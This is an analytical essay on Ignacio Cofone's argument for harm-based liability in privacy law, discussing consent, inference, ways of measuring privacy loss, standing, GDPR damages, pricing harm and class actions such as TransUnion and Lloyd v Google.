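# Ignacio Cofone's proposal for harm-based liability for data and AI harms

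## Why Cofone rejects consent and checklists as the basis of privacy law

Ignacio Cofone is Professor of Law and Regulation of AI at Oxford. According to the University of Oxford's profile page, *Ignacio Cofone*, he previously held the Canada Research Chair in AI Law and Data Governance at McGill University and has worked with Canada's privacy commissioner on overhauling the country's privacy law. His book *The Privacy Fallacy: Harm and Power in the Information Economy* (2023) is about privacy law, the rules on how organisations collect, process and share personal information. Under most of these rules, a company is liable for breaking its promises or skipping required steps. Cofone wants it to be liable for the harm its use of data does to people, even if it kept every promise and completed every step.

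### Contract and tort

In the book's *Introduction* (2023), Cofone contrasts contract law with tort law. Contract law governs exchanges that people agree to, such as buying groceries, where each side knows roughly what it gives and gets. Tort law governs harm that people do to others, with or without an agreement. For example, a driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian owes compensation even if the two had never met. Cofone claims that legislators modeled privacy law on contract law, while the harms that data practices cause look more like pollution.

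He traces the pattern to 1973, when an American advisory committee drew up the Fair Information Principles. The book's first chapter, *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy*, describes how they developed from guidelines into statutes in Europe, Canada, Japan and elsewhere. Versions differ, but all aim to give people control over their information, chiefly by telling them what a company will do with it (notice) and letting them accept or refuse (choice). In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, mostly checks whether companies did what their own privacy policies promised. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further by requiring companies to state their purposes, how long they keep data and who receives it. It also gives individuals rights, such as having their data erased or moved to another provider, and imposes procedural duties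 on companies, such as assessing the impact of risky processing or appointing a data protection officer.

Cofone treats both American and European privacy law as resting on consent, but that description fits American law better. Under the GDPR, consent is only one of six lawful grounds for processing data, and companies often rely on another, such as their "legitimate interests". His case against European law therefore depends largely on his separate complaint about procedure.

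### What consent cannot cover

Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in the 2000s that an average person would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies of every site they used. Cofone thinks consent would still be a problem if everyone read them. Someone who buys a phone plan without reading the terms still knows they are paying for phone service, but someone who clicks "I agree" on a privacy policy doesn't know what they are handing over, so the agreement lacks the basic mutual understanding that a contract needs. Hartzog and Solove (2026), in *Privacy as Contract?*, likewise conclude that current contract law lacks the right tools for privacy.

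The main reason for this ignorance is inference, in which a system draws a conclusion about a person from other data, often with a probability attached. Cofone (2024), in *Harm and Power in the Information Economy*, gives the examples of Spotify inferring personality and emotions from listening habits and health insurers inferring medical risks from wearable devices. Small disclosures can also be combined to cause harm. In *Beyond Data Ownership*, Cofone discusses two American lawsuits over shop receipts, one showing a card's expiry date and the other too many digits of the card number. Either detail looks trivial alone, but a thief who collected enough of them could duplicate a card. Outside Cofone's own work, *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, in the *California Law Review Online*, supports the premise by describing how a stalker could reconstruct a victim's probable location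 from device signals and other people's posts, with no new disclosure by the victim. If people can't foresee what others will infer from their data, their consent to its collection is uninformed about what matters most. Legislators who try to list harmful uses in advance face much the same difficulty.

Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, tested whether such uncertainty explains why people who say they value privacy give data away for so little. A common rival explanation is the temptation of an immediate reward. Cofone offered 357 people in the United States a $7 Starbucks voucher if a website could publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if it could not. They could choose at once or wait a week for details about the website. People who fear temptation should be willing to pay to lock in privacy early, while people who lack information should be willing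 to pay to wait. When choosing early and waiting were both free, 22% waited. When waiting cost $1, 14% still waited. When choosing early cost $1, 61% waited and 10% paid to lock in the private voucher.

Cofone reads this as a preference for keeping options open, and therefore as evidence that uncertainty matters more than temptation. The evidence is weak, because the comparison is between only 17 people who paid to wait and 12 who paid to lock in privacy. The large shift towards waiting has a simpler explanation, since waiting was worth a dollar more in that group. A favourite coffee is also very different from a medical inference, so the results may not apply to both.

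Individual consent would be inadequate even if people had perfect foresight, because much personal information is relational: data about one person also reveals something about others who are connected or similar to that person. A group photo is the simplest example. TikTok can also infer a good deal about someone without an account from their age, gender and place of residence, because it holds data on so many similar people. One user's consent, however well informed, can't replace the consent of everyone else it exposes. Better information could in principle answer the argument from inference, but not this objection to individual consent itself.

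Many companies that hold a person's data never dealt with that person. Data brokers, for example, buy records, combine them and sell the resulting profiles. These companies have no agreement with the person that the law could enforce or improve, so any duty they owe must come from another source. Tort law routinely imposes duties between strangers.

The remaining premise is that companies face a moral hazard once they have consent, because they can increase a risk that other people bear. Cofone develops this premise in *Beyond Data Ownership*, which argues against proposals to let people own and sell their data. A company pays for safeguards that mostly benefit the people in its database, and it keeps the revenue from sharing data while they bear the added risk. If better encryption cost $1 per user and spared each user $5 in expected losses, a company obliged only to obtain consent would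 save $1 per user by not using it.

Cofone's example is the queer dating app Grindr, which in January 2021 faced a fine of 10% of its global turnover from Norway's data protection authority over the data it sent to third parties. The authority found a take-it-or-leave-it policy inadequate for information as sensitive as sexual orientation and HIV status. The example fits Cofone's argument a little awkwardly, since the regulator caught Grindr by applying consent rules strictly.

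The incentive problem would remain even if a user foresaw everything and charged accordingly, because the price would be fixed beforehand and wouldn't change with how carefully the company behaved afterwards. Cofone therefore concludes that part of a company's costs must depend on the harm that later occurs. He concedes that the problem is smaller under existing statutes, since they don't rely on consent alone.

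These premises support rejecting consent more strongly than they support adopting liability. In *How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law*, Bambauer (2024) also thinks that requiring consent for each use of data is unprincipled and impractical, but proposes defined zones of privacy and clear safe harbours, which are practices the law declares permissible in advance. Someone who prefers liability to this approach has to believe that lawmakers can't draw such lines well enough beforehand.

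### Harm alongside compliance

Cofone argues in the 2024 essay that most privacy harms depend on what a company infers and how it later uses the result, rather than on a practice that a legislator could simply ban. A company can carry out an impact assessment or appoint a data protection officer and still cause the harm. He adds that procedural rules favour large companies over new ones.

Cofone's main example is Facebook. In 2016 journalists found that the company let advertisers filter who saw their ads by race, gender, nationality and other protected characteristics, and that some of them used the filters to hide housing ads from racialised users. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued, and Facebook agreed to remove its "ethnic affinity" filter. But advertisers who wanted to exclude the same people still had other ways to do it. They could select people who liked Telemundo, a Spanish-language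 television network, or gay tourism websites, and Facebook went on sorting its users into more than 5,000 categories.

Cofone concludes that Facebook has enough power to discriminate while complying with both antidiscrimination law and privacy law. The claim about antidiscrimination law is doubtful, because the US Supreme Court held in 2015 that housing practices with unjustified discriminatory effects can violate the Fair Housing Act even without intent to discriminate. Targeting by proxy may therefore well be unlawful. This helps his broader argument, since a rule about effects has some chance of preventing discrimination by proxy, while removing one listed filter had almost no chance of doing so.

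### Is the privacy fallacy a contradiction?

Cofone defines the privacy fallacy as believing that privacy has value in itself but protecting it only against tangible consequences, such as fraud, lost work or injury. He gives the example of Tyler Clementi, an 18-year-old student whose roommate secretly filmed him with another man in 2010 and shared the video. Clementi later killed himself. Cofone argues that it would be a case of the fallacy to think that preventing the suicide would have solved the invasion of Clementi's privacy.

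Whether there is a contradiction depends on what else the person believes. A legislator who says that privacy is valuable in itself, but that preventing fraud is enough to protect it, contradicts himself. A judge could consistently believe that the loss is real but that courts should compensate only for financial loss and injury, because they are bad at establishing the loss of privacy and putting a monetary value on it. The law already leaves many real wrongs without a remedy, including most lies. The judge may be mistaken about what courts can do, but Cofone can only answer this argument with a workable test of harm.

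Other people deny that privacy has any value beyond the consequences it prevents. In the 2024 essay, Cofone counts this view as the fallacy too, although it is consistent. To answer it, he needs an argument that privacy matters for its own sake, and the examples in *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy* mostly don't supply one. He cites a study by the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse of orchestras that held auditions behind a curtain. The curtain raised each woman's chance of passing the first round by 50%. This is a good reply to the claim that only people with something to hide need privacy, but the curtain was valuable because it prevented discrimination, which is a consequence.

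### Useful processing and the value of control

Nikita Aggarwal, a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in an online symposium on the book that processing personal data can increase people's autonomy as well as reduce it. Lenders with more data can offer better terms to people with thin credit files, and credit helps people get housing and education. If the law treated drawing an inference as a harm in itself, it would exclude these borrowers while trying to protect them.

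Cofone (2025), in *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 1*, replied that it would be bad law and bad policy to call all data processing harmful. He defines a privacy loss as only a gain in what others know or can infer about a person, and many such losses wrong nobody. He argues that individual consent no longer separates harmful practices from the rest. This reply answers the objection, but only by making his definition of harm the sole test of which practices are harmful. Aggarwal also argues that nobody can know in advance which uses will help and which will hurt, but this is a stronger argument against early bans than against compensation afterwards.

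Others object that control is worth keeping. In *Information Privacy and the Critique of Control*, Zeitouni (2026) separates three easily confused criticisms: that notice and choice fails, that individuals can't manage their own data in modern digital environments, and that control should not be a central value of privacy law. Someone can accept that the existing tools fail and still think control matters. Zeitouni draws on social and behavioural science to argue that a sense of control is essential to autonomy and selfhood, and would treat control as a continuing negotiation of boundaries instead of a single moment of consent. Birnhack's *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)* similarly argues that critics wrongly reduce control to notice and consent.

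Cofone wrote in the 2025 reply that consent matters in privacy, but that online agreements at scale aren't a meaningful form of it. His view of individual rights seems to have softened. In 2023 he called additions such as the right to be forgotten, which lets people have old data erased, "a band-aid solution, rather than a cure". The 2026 voucher article recommends that right and better transparency, so that people can revise a choice once they learn more. The two positions are compatible if such rights help people without determining whether a company must pay for harm, but the article gives individual choice a larger role than the book did.

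Cofone argues that liability should work alongside regulation, as it does in traffic law. Legislators require working lights and set speed limits because these rules prevent many accidents, but a careless driver who obeyed them all is still liable for a crash. Cofone would have regulators put less effort into reinforcing individual control and more into systemic risk, the dangers that come from the business models behind data practices. In the 2025 reply, he supports banning some high-risk practices and auditing facial recognition systems for racial bias before anyone deploys them. Scott Skinner-Thompson, who reviewed the book for Jotwell in 2024, read it as a case for government to set the substance of privacy protection, with compensation for victims as well.

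## What counts as privacy harm and how it could be priced

### Loss, harm and consequence

Cofone distinguishes privacy loss from privacy harm and consequential harm, though courts often confuse them. A privacy harm is a privacy loss that is wrongful because someone exploits the person's information for gain, contrary to the social value of privacy. He calls any tangible damage that follows, such as fraud, a consequential harm.

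Grindr's users lost privacy when the app shared their data, because the companies that received it could tell who was gay or HIV-positive. In Cofone's view, the users also suffered a privacy harm, because Grindr profited from their sensitive information and disregarded what disclosing it could do to them. If an employer had obtained the data and fired a user, the dismissal would have been a consequential harm, but the users who kept their jobs were wronged too. By contrast, a man who tells a friend about his diagnosis loses some privacy without being wronged.

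The book compares privacy harm to battery, the tort of touching someone without permission. Zeide (2024), in *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference*, explains that battery law compensates people for physical injury, although the wrong lies in the violation of their autonomy. For example, a patient whose surgeon operates without permission has a claim even if the operation goes well, and can also claim for any medical bills. The comparison shows that the law already separates a wrong from its consequences. It fits Cofone's proposal less well on consent, because a touch is usually a battery when the person did not consent to it, and he wants privacy law to depend on consent as little as possible.

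Cofone defines privacy harm in terms of exploitation. His book, as quoted by Zeide, calls it "the wrong of producing unjustified privacy losses for others for private gain". To decide whether a loss is unjustified, a court would look at who is involved, what type of information it is, and how the company collected, processed or shared it. It would then ask whether the practice undermines the things privacy protects, such as autonomy, trust, intimacy and democratic self-government. Cofone wrote in 2025 that without a basis like this, a new system of liability would go back to counting only material losses.

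### Measuring a loss

Cofone and Robertson (2018), in *Privacy Harms*, gave privacy loss a mathematical form using Bayesian statistics, a standard method for updating beliefs on new evidence. In their example, Ben is thinking of hiring Abby and wants to know how good an employee she would be. He starts with a prior, which is a range of beliefs drawn from what he knows about workers in general. Each clue about Abby, such as where she went to college, turns his prior into a better-informed posterior. Abby's privacy is the standard deviation of Ben's beliefs, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Her privacy loss is the amount by which that spread falls:

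L = σ(before) − σ(after)

If the prior and each clue follow bell curves with standard deviations σ₀ and s, the spread after N clues is √(σ₀²s² / (Nσ₀² + s²)). If σ₀ and s are both 3, the first clue reduces the spread from 3 to about 2.1 and the second reduces it to about 1.7, so Abby loses more than twice as much privacy from the first clue as from the second. Under this model, privacy comes in degrees, and a person can lose some of it without anyone revealing a secret.

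The model produces a stranger result for some yes-or-no facts. Suppose that 2% of people have a medical condition, and that a certain shopping pattern appears in 60% of people with the condition and 2% of people without it. Among 10,000 people, 200 have the condition, and 120 of them show the pattern. So do 196 of the 9,800 people without the condition. An insurer that sees the pattern in a customer's records should raise its estimate of the chance that the customer has the condition from 2% to about 38% (120 of 316).

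By this formula, the customer has gained privacy, though most people would say she has lost it. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no belief with probability p is √(p(1−p)), which here rises from 0.14 to 0.49 because the insurer was almost sure she was healthy and now isn't. Customers without the pattern lose some privacy by the same measure, since their probability falls to 0.8% and the standard deviation to 0.09. The average standard deviation across all customers falls from 0.14 to 0.10, so the formula registers a loss for the group but a gain for the people the insurer has flagged.

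Cofone and Robertson accept results like this. They discuss a lurid allegation about the student days of David Cameron, the former British prime minister. Hardly anyone had considered the possibility before, so the allegation made people less certain about him. Cofone and Robertson conclude that it gave him more privacy and a worse reputation, even if it was true. That conclusion is hard to accept in the case of a customer who really has the condition, because the insurer's belief has moved closer to a truth she may want to hide. The verbal definition, a gain in what others know or can infer, handles her case better but doesn't provide a numerical measure.

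Of the 316 people the insurer flags, 196 don't have the condition. Cofone and Robertson argue that a false belief about someone damages their reputation but not their privacy. They conclude that truth should matter to a reputation claim but should be no defence to a privacy claim. A correction can repair a reputation, whereas more true information makes a privacy loss worse. In their view, courts can presume harm when someone has lost privacy but should ask for evidence when the complaint is about reputation. Two customers with the same 38% score would therefore have different claims if the insurer's suspicion was right about one and wrong about the other.

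### The three-step test

American federal courts hear a claim only if the person bringing it has standing, which requires a concrete injury among other things. Cofone, in *Privacy Standing* (2022), proposes that judges take three steps to decide whether a privacy claim meets this requirement:

1. Did the person lose privacy?
2. Was the loss a privacy harm, given the values that privacy serves?
3. Does tort law or a statute make that harm an actionable wrong?

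Caprice Roberts, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, thinks the test is narrow enough to avoid a flood of claims, because a case can fail at any step. Roberts also describes Cofone's comparison with environmental torts, where cause and effect may be far apart and courts have sometimes accepted a probability of injury.

The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* is a difficult case for the test. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had wrongly marked people as potential terrorists. Hua (2026), in *How Close Is Close Enough*, reports that the class had 8,185 members. TransUnion had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, while the alerts on the other 6,332 stayed in its files. The class sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires reasonable procedures to keep credit files accurate. The Court held that an intangible injury must have a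 "close relationship" to a harm that courts have traditionally recognised. It found that sending out a false alert was close enough to defamation but keeping one in a database was not, so the 6,332 lost.

Cofone's third step is easy here, since the statute covers everyone in the class. The second is plausible for everyone too, because TransUnion made money from these files while taking too little care over their accuracy. The first step is harder. The businesses that received alerts formed a false belief. Cofone and Robertson would class that as damage to reputation, as they did with *Spokeo v. Robins*, a similar case about inaccurate profiles on a people-search website. No outsider learned anything, true or false, about the 6,332. A judge who applied the 2018 model literally might therefore find no privacy loss in either group.

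Cofone clearly wants a different result. Pasquale (2024), in *Valuing Privacy Harms while Structuring Data Governance*, quotes the book's advice that courts take "the opposite direction of the US Supreme Court". Courts could do so by counting any damaging classification as a loss, accurate or not, but this would blur the line between privacy and reputation. They could also defer to Congress. Jotwell's reviewer notes that Cofone cites Justice Thomas's dissent, which defended Congress's power to create and define rights. Solove and Citron (2021), in *Standing and Privacy Harms*, likewise call the ruling a usurpation of legislative power. Deference to Congress would help the 6,332 people even if they had lost no privacy, so the argument for it depends little on Cofone's definition.

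*TransUnion* has had less effect on privacy cases than some critics feared. Hua examined more than 570 cases from 2018 to 2024 in which people sued under privacy statutes. Judges found a concrete injury in 63% of cases before the ruling and 57% afterwards. The true effect could be larger, because lawyers may have stopped bringing their weakest claims or taken them to state courts, which generally don't require standing. Hua also found that success depended on the statute, the region and the historical harm to which claimants compared their own.

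### Non-material damage in Europe

Article 82 of the GDPR allows claims for material and non-material damage. A claimant must show an infringement of the regulation, damage, and a causal link between them (Arpali, 2026, *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non-Material Damages*).

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted damage generously. The Austrian postal service had inferred that a man had an affinity with a far-right party, but hadn't passed the inference on to anyone, so his position was much like that of the 6,332 people in *TransUnion*. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, he found the inference insulting and shameful, and claimed €1,000. In his case, the Court held in 2023 that an infringement alone doesn't entitle anyone to compensation, but that damage doesn't have to reach any threshold of seriousness.

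Inside Privacy's *Rounding Up Five Recent CJEU Cases on GDPR Compensation* describes another claimant, who sued after a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency put millions of people's data online. Nobody had misused her data, but she feared that someone would, and the Court accepted that such fear can amount to damage. A later ruling, which Ropes & Gray's *This Week in Data/Cyber/Tech* summarises, added that even a brief loss of control over data can count as damage, "however slight" that damage is and even if the claimant can't prove that a third party saw the data. Claimants must still do more than allege fear.

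These rulings protect much of what Cofone calls privacy harm, but they differ from his proposal in two ways. The claimant must show that the company broke the regulation, whereas Cofone would also hold a compliant company liable. The claimant must also prove that they personally suffered damage, so courts may have to judge whether an individual's fears are sincere. Arpali finds that national courts still face uncertainty about proof and the amount of compensation.

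### Surveillance without profit

Zeide, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, doubts that the concept of exploitation can cover institutions that don't pursue profit. Schools monitor what students read and write online to prevent suicide and violence, but this may also discourage students from exploring ideas or speaking freely. Cofone anticipated the complaint that his standard is vague by pointing out that judges already decide what is "reasonable" or "highly offensive". Zeide replies that his standard asks more of judges because they would have to choose between contested values. In *Recognizing Privacy Harm* (2026), Zeide extends the objection to healthcare, where surveillance may also be protective.

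In *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 2*, Cofone (2025) concedes that liability gives courts some power over such choices, and that this could have serious drawbacks in some political settings. He describes exploitation as treating people as a means to "self-serving ends", of which profit is only one. By this definition, a school that reads students' messages mainly to protect itself from lawsuits could be exploiting them, but a school that watches them too closely out of real concern would not be, however much harm it did. The definition also leaves out careless harm, such as when an organisation exposes people's secrets by mistake and gains nothing. Cofone would have to drop the requirement of gain in such cases or leave them to other law.

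### Individual preferences

Guggenberger (2024), in *Privacy Beyond Consent*, argues that courts will still have to consider consent when they define harm. Cofone compares data practices to defective cars, whose buyers can't accept the risk that the engine will explode. Guggenberger answers that people express their identity by sharing intimate photos or information about their sexuality, whereas nobody wants to do so by losing an arm. A court therefore can't tell whether publishing such a photo was harmful without knowing what the person wanted. He agrees that data security is easier, since nobody wants to be hacked.

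Cofone replied that privacy does not require an inquiry into individual preferences and that a well-designed system of liability would use an objective standard. An objective standard works well for setting the size of an award, because a court can ask how a reasonable person would feel about a practice without questioning each victim. It works less well for deciding whether there was a wrong at all. If a magazine prints nude photos of two models and only one of them agreed, the difference is permission, and any reasonable-person test would have to consider it. Guggenberger is right about this, but his point is compatible with most of Cofone's proposal, because a court could take real permission seriously and still give no weight to a click on "I agree".

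The objection is stronger against the 2018 model, in which a privacy loss hurts Abby to the extent that she dislikes it. Under Cofone's later definition, harm depends instead on whether someone exploited her in a way that goes against privacy's social value. This makes the harm easier for others to judge, but a person who welcomed the practice might wonder why the law treats her as a victim.

### A list of harms instead of a definition

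In *Privacy Harms*, an article with the same title as the 2018 paper, Citron and Solove distinguish physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms, and argue that courts should recognise more of them. Many look trivial in isolation, such as one unwanted email, but add up when thousands of companies each cause a little annoyance to millions of people. They also argue that a lawsuit shouldn't require harm if its purpose is to enforce the law and not to compensate anyone.

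Several of Citron and Solove's categories, including physical injury and economic loss, are consequential harms in Cofone's terms. A judge may find a list easier to use than a theory of exploitation, because each type resembles something courts already deal with. The list would also help some of the people whom Cofone's definition leaves out. Students at an overprotective school, for example, could point to the chilling effect on what they read. But a list doesn't explain what makes its items matters of privacy. *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticizes the field more generally for having stopped defining its subject. Citron and Solove's argument about purpose is probably the better policy answer to *TransUnion*, since Congress wrote the statute partly to make agencies keep accurate files, but the Court has ruled out that argument in federal cases.

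### Putting a price on privacy harm

A court that finds a privacy harm still has to set the damages, and Pasquale asks what method would be fair. He describes a settlement by the American insurer Aetna, which had sent about 12,000 people letters in envelopes whose clear windows revealed that they took HIV drugs. Aetna paid $17 million, an average of about $1,400 per person. The settlement promised each recipient at least $500 and allowed those who suffered further financial or emotional harm to claim up to $20,000. In Britain, a famous model won £3,500 after the press published photographs of her leaving a drug rehabilitation clinic. Pasquale thinks this was too little for her distress.

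Cofone proposes two methods, both based on awards that courts already make. The first treats privacy harm as an injury to dignity, because the company has used a person merely as a means to its own ends. He thinks this suits continental Europe, where the law has long linked privacy to dignity. His benchmark is the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which awarded non-financial damages in about two-thirds of the cases where it found a privacy violation, at an average of €16,000 per person. If the other third received no such damages, the average across all violations was about €10,700. The awards show how courts value an affront to dignity, but they are little help in pricing commercial exploitation because they were made against states, which seldom violate privacy for profit.

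The second method estimates how much distress a reasonable person would have suffered and sets compensation at what local courts award for similar distress in other cases. Cofone thinks this fits most common law countries, and cites the British case *Vidal-Hall* as a precedent. The amount doesn't depend on the claimant's own feelings, which matters because many people never discover what a company has inferred about them and so feel nothing. Cofone notes that common law courts in some jurisdictions have awarded as much as $100,000 for emotional distress, but the model's £3,500 shows how much lower a privacy award can be. If precedents differ by a factor of 20 or more, a judge told to follow them still has a great deal of freedom.

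Neither benchmark is easy to apply to millions of people. At €16,000 each, the €9.6 million fine that Grindr first faced in Norway would have compensated 600 users. The fine was a tenth of Grindr's annual revenue, so a full year's revenue would have compensated only about 6,000. Disclosure of HIV treatment is about as serious as privacy harms get, yet the settlement in Aetna's case was less than a tenth of the €192 million that those affected would have received at €16,000 each.

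A large total doesn't prove that the price is wrong. A driver who injures ten pedestrians owes each of them full compensation. A better reason for caution is that people who sue alone, often at great expense, tend to have suffered unusually serious intrusions, so their awards are a poor guide to the right compensation for someone whose advertising profile has become slightly more accurate. The amount should depend on how much others learned and how sensitive it was, but Cofone's two methods include no way to adjust for either.

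Cofone (2023) starts from much smaller sums in *Certifying Privacy Class Actions*, where he notes that even wilful violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act bring only $100 to $1,000 each in statutory damages. At one violation per person, the total for the whole *TransUnion* class would be between $0.8 million and $8.2 million, compared with $819 million at $100,000 per person. Zeide reports that the book also suggests capping statutory damages to make liability for privacy harm workable. A cap would keep the totals manageable, but legislators would then set the price, and the analogy with dignity or distress would do little more than justify awarding some compensation.

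Pasquale also asks whether members of a class should receive equal shares. Cofone's distinctions suggest an answer close to Aetna's settlement: everyone who suffered the same privacy harm would receive the same basic payment, and those who could prove consequential harm would receive more. Pasquale sees the basic payment of $500 as a deterrent, paid to people who may have suffered nothing, but on Cofone's account it could be compensation for the exposure itself. The larger payments are harder to defend. Pasquale imagines that one person in a thousand was disowned or fired and lost $1 million or more. In a group of 12,000, that would be 12 people, and the settlement offered each of them no more than $20,000.

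## How liability would deter companies and reach harms spread over many people

### Does the company have to be at fault?

Cofone (2023) proposes in *Privacy as Corporate Accountability* that a company's duty to pay for privacy harm could come from a statutory standard or from a country's tort law. Pasquale reports that Cofone wants legislation to guarantee a right to sue without proof of material harm, and to stop companies from removing that right through their terms of service. Following data protection rules would not be a complete defence. Compensation would depend on how much harm the victim suffered, not on how badly the company behaved or what it foresaw.

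This leaves open whether a company must have been careless to be liable. Under negligence, people owe compensation for harm they cause only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they owe it however careful they were. Under either rule, the amount can depend on how much harm the victim suffered. For example, a driver who looks away for a second and breaks a pianist's hand may owe compensation for a lost career, though the carelessness was slight.

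Cofone doesn't clearly commit to one standard of liability. His most detailed argument, in *Beyond Data Ownership*, is for strict liability. In the 2024 essay, he compared companies to a driver whom a judge finds "insufficiently careful", which describes negligence. In 2025, he suggested that companies could be liable for breaching a broad standard such as data minimisation, which requires them to use no more data than a task needs. Pasquale says that Cofone weighs negligence against no-fault liability in the book, but doesn't say which Cofone prefers.

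The choice of liability standard matters if, for example, hackers break into a well-protected database. The company would owe nothing under negligence but would have to pay under strict liability. Under a data minimisation standard, its liability would depend on whether it had kept data it didn't need. Cofone's definition of privacy harm complicates strict liability because it requires exploitation, and a company that took every reasonable precaution could argue that it exploited nobody. Judges would therefore end up assessing the company's conduct, even though strict liability is meant to apply regardless of fault.

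### The argument for strict liability

*Beyond Data Ownership* relies on a standard distinction in the economics of accidents between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Courts applying negligence ask whether a driver was attentive, but rarely whether the trip was worth making. Likewise, a company that shares data carefully with 500 partners would owe nothing under negligence for the risk that remains, even if sharing with five would have been much safer. Strict liability would give the company a reason to consider the risk of every transfer.

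A negligence rule encourages victims to be careful too, such as by looking before they cross the road, since they bear the loss whenever the other side took reasonable care. Cofone argues that this advantage is irrelevant to privacy, because people can do almost nothing to prevent harm once a company has their data. That is a slight exaggeration for consequential harms such as identity theft, which people can make less likely by freezing their credit files. It is much closer to the truth for exploitation itself, since people can't guard against an inference they don't know about.

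The company also tends to know more than a regulator about what it infers and who buys the results. A regulator has to discover these facts before it can write a sensible rule, whereas liability gives the company a reason to act on what it already knows. Cofone adds that courts can identify harm after it happens more easily than consumers can predict it. But victims may know even less than regulators, and people who never find out about an inference won't sue over it. Kaminski (2024) partly answers this objection in *Data Protection*, arguing that lawsuits can bring out information when regulators have become too close to the companies they supervise.

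Cofone also argues that strict liability would cost companies less than paying people a fair price in advance. Suppose a practice gives each user a one in 1,000 chance of losing $5,000. The average loss is $5, but most people dislike risk and might want $8 to accept this one. A company that compensates only the people who lose money would pay an average of $5 per user. This comparison leaves out legal costs, which could easily exceed the $3 saving.

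### Deterrence when companies often escape

Suppose a data practice earns a company $4 million and harms 2 million people by $5 each, for a total of $10 million in harm. Hardly anyone would sue for $5, so the company's expected liability is close to zero and it continues the practice.

A class action can make the practice unprofitable because one person sues on behalf of everyone affected. If the suit were certain to succeed, the company would owe $10 million and would do better to abandon the practice. If the chance of success were 30%, the expected cost would be only $3 million, and the company could still expect a profit of $1 million. The chance would have to exceed 40% for the company to expect a loss.

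The standard remedy in law and economics is to divide the harm by the probability that the company will have to pay:

damages = harm ÷ probability of liability = $10 million ÷ 0.3 ≈ $33.3 million

The company's expected cost is then $10 million, equal to the harm. But each member of a successful class would receive about $16.67 for a $5 loss, while *Beyond Data Ownership* calls for compensation equal to the harm, and the 2023 chapter likewise ties the amount to what the victim suffered. Under the formula, two people with identical losses would receive different amounts if the company that harmed one of them was better at hiding what it did. Courts would also have to estimate the probability. If they used 30% when the true figure was 60%, the company's expected cost would be $20 million, twice the harm.

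Public fines could close the gap while leaving compensation at $5 each. With expected damages of $3 million, fines would have to add more than $1 million on average to make the practice unprofitable, or $7 million to make the company bear the full cost of the harm. If a regulator had a 50% chance of catching the company, the corresponding fines would be $2 million and $14 million. Cofone was only partly right when he wrote in 2025 that public enforcement avoids the problem of valuing harm because it separates the sanction from compensation. A regulator doesn't have to value each person's loss, but it does need a rough estimate of the total to set a fine that is neither too small nor ruinous.

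### Suing as a group

Cofone thinks private claims work best with collective redress, such as class actions, which decide many people's similar claims together. In his article on class actions, he points out that most individual privacy claims in the United States would end up in small claims courts, whose decisions set no precedent, so even people who sued and won would do little to clarify the law for anyone else. Class actions spread the cost of a case, and the lawyers usually take their fee from the winnings.

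An American judge must certify a class action before it can go ahead, and certification requires questions of fact or law common to the whole class. Privacy cases often fail at this stage because judges look for consequential harms, such as fraud or lost work, which only some members of the class have suffered. Some courts have looked for other common features, such as the money people spent protecting themselves after a breach or a company's offer of free credit monitoring, but these also vary from person to person.

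Cofone would have judges look first at the loss of privacy when deciding whether claimants share a harm. In *Frank v. Gaos*, users sued Google for passing their search terms to the websites they clicked on. The consequences may have differed between users, but they all lost privacy to those websites through the same practice. Cofone proposes that judges presume a shared privacy harm in such cases. If the claimants' losses came from different practices, they would have to prove what they had in common. People who suffered damage beyond the loss of privacy could form subclasses, each with its own representative.

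Cofone's objective standard would help here too, but he accepts that losses within a class vary with the information shared and with what others already know. A search for HIV symptoms, for example, reveals much more about a person than a search for cake recipes. His proposal is therefore more useful for showing that everyone in the class has a claim than for deciding how much each claim is worth.

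Cofone applies the same reasoning to *TransUnion*, arguing that the false alerts reduced the privacy of everyone in the class, including the people whose alerts never left the agency's files. This conflicts with his 2018 paper with Robertson, which treated false beliefs as a matter of reputation rather than privacy.

### *Lloyd v Google*

A British case tested whether shared harm can support a mass claim. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued Google on behalf of about 4 million iPhone users. He alleged that in 2011 and 2012 Google had bypassed the privacy settings of Apple's Safari browser to track them for advertising. Lloyd sought the same sum for each user for losing control of their data, without trying to prove what had happened to any of them individually. His side suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion in total.

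The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in 2021. It held that the Data Protection Act 1998 allowed compensation for material damage or distress caused by a breach, but not for the breach itself. It also held that, even if loss of control counted, a court would need to know how far Google had tracked each person. The facts common to the whole class could describe someone who had visited a single participating website and never received a targeted advert, which the Court thought too little to justify damages.

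Cofone's theory could overcome the first obstacle if Parliament made privacy harm a ground for compensation. British precedent doesn't do so. *Vidal-Hall*, the case he relies on, arose from the same Safari tracking, but the claimants there said they had been distressed. The EU rulings on loss of control are closer to what he wants, but they require each claimant to prove damage.

The second obstacle is harder to overcome because heavy and light users lost different amounts of privacy. Bringing the claim in tort instead of under statute might not help. In 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected a similar tort claim on behalf of about 1.6 million patients whose records a London hospital trust had passed to Google's DeepMind, again because the patients' circumstances differed too much.

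One solution would be to sort people into bands by how much Google had tracked them, if its records allowed this. Another would be a fixed statutory sum for everyone, but then compensation would no longer depend on each victim's harm. The Supreme Court described a two-stage procedure, in which a representative establishes the breach and individuals then claim their own damages. For small claims, few people would find the second stage worth the cost, so the original problem would remain.

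*Towards Collective Redress for Data Harms under the GDPR* focuses on collective claims over unlawful data processing that is central to how large technology companies make money, because individuals can hardly detect or remedy the harm alone. Some harms are spread too widely even for a group claim. Cofone concedes in *Beyond Data Ownership* that nobody can form a class to sue over damage to democracy, and he recommends legal limits on how companies use data that apply regardless of what people have agreed to.

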